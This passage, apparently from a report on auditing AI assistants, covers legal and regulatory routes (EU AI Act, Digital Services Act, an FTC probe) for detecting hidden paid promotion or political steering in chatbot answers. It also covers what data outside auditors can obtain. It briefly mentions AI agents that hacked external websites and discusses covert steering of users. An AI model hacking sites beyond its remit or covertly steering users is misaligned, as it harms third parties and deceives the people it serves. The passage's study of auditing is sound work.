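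The digital rights group EFF (2026) and two other organisations object that the proposal violates the right to free expression. They also argue that no "unaltered" baseline exists, because developers make subjective choices at every stage of building a model. This second argument is a strong objection to calling any reference model neutral, especially on politics. It matters less for paid promotion, because a user can reasonably want to know about a payment even if nobody can define an unbiased list of running shoes.

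The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to AI agents that hacked external websites and does not mention hidden promotion.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour and meet a condition about harm. A shopper who buys brand A instead of an equally good rival is barely harmed. Steering people toward an unsafe drug or a ruinous loan would be a much clearer case of harm. Camargo notes that tiny effects can add up over many users, but he does not claim that hidden steering automatically breaks the law.

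### What outside auditors can obtain

The EU's Digital Services Act may soon give outsiders more access. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties apply from January 2027, so auditors cannot yet rely on them as of December 2026.

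Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, set out what will change:

- OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public health, and undergo independent audits.
- Vetted researchers can request data for studies of those risks.
- Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can request data that is already public on ChatGPT's interface.
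- OpenAI must publish a repository of its advertisements.

A study of political steering fits these rules better than one of running shoes, because a preference for one shoe is very unlikely to be a systemic risk. The advertising repository may not help either, since a provider that hides a promotion is unlikely to list it there. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover, because the designation is based on its search function, which has about 159 million EU users, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but the Commission has not settled this.

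No one yet knows whether vetted researchers will be able to get hidden prompts or change logs. But the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the data rules to study generated answers, specifically whether Google's AI Overviews divert readers from news sites.

For now, most outside auditors depend on the access providers choose to offer. Anyone can question a public assistant, and some developers publish their weights. When Cai and colleagues surveyed services in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens at each step, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none. Several providers had already restricted a related feature after researchers showed that it could reveal a model's full set of token scores. An auditor who needs the system prompt or the training data generally has to persuade the provider to share it or a regulator to demand it.
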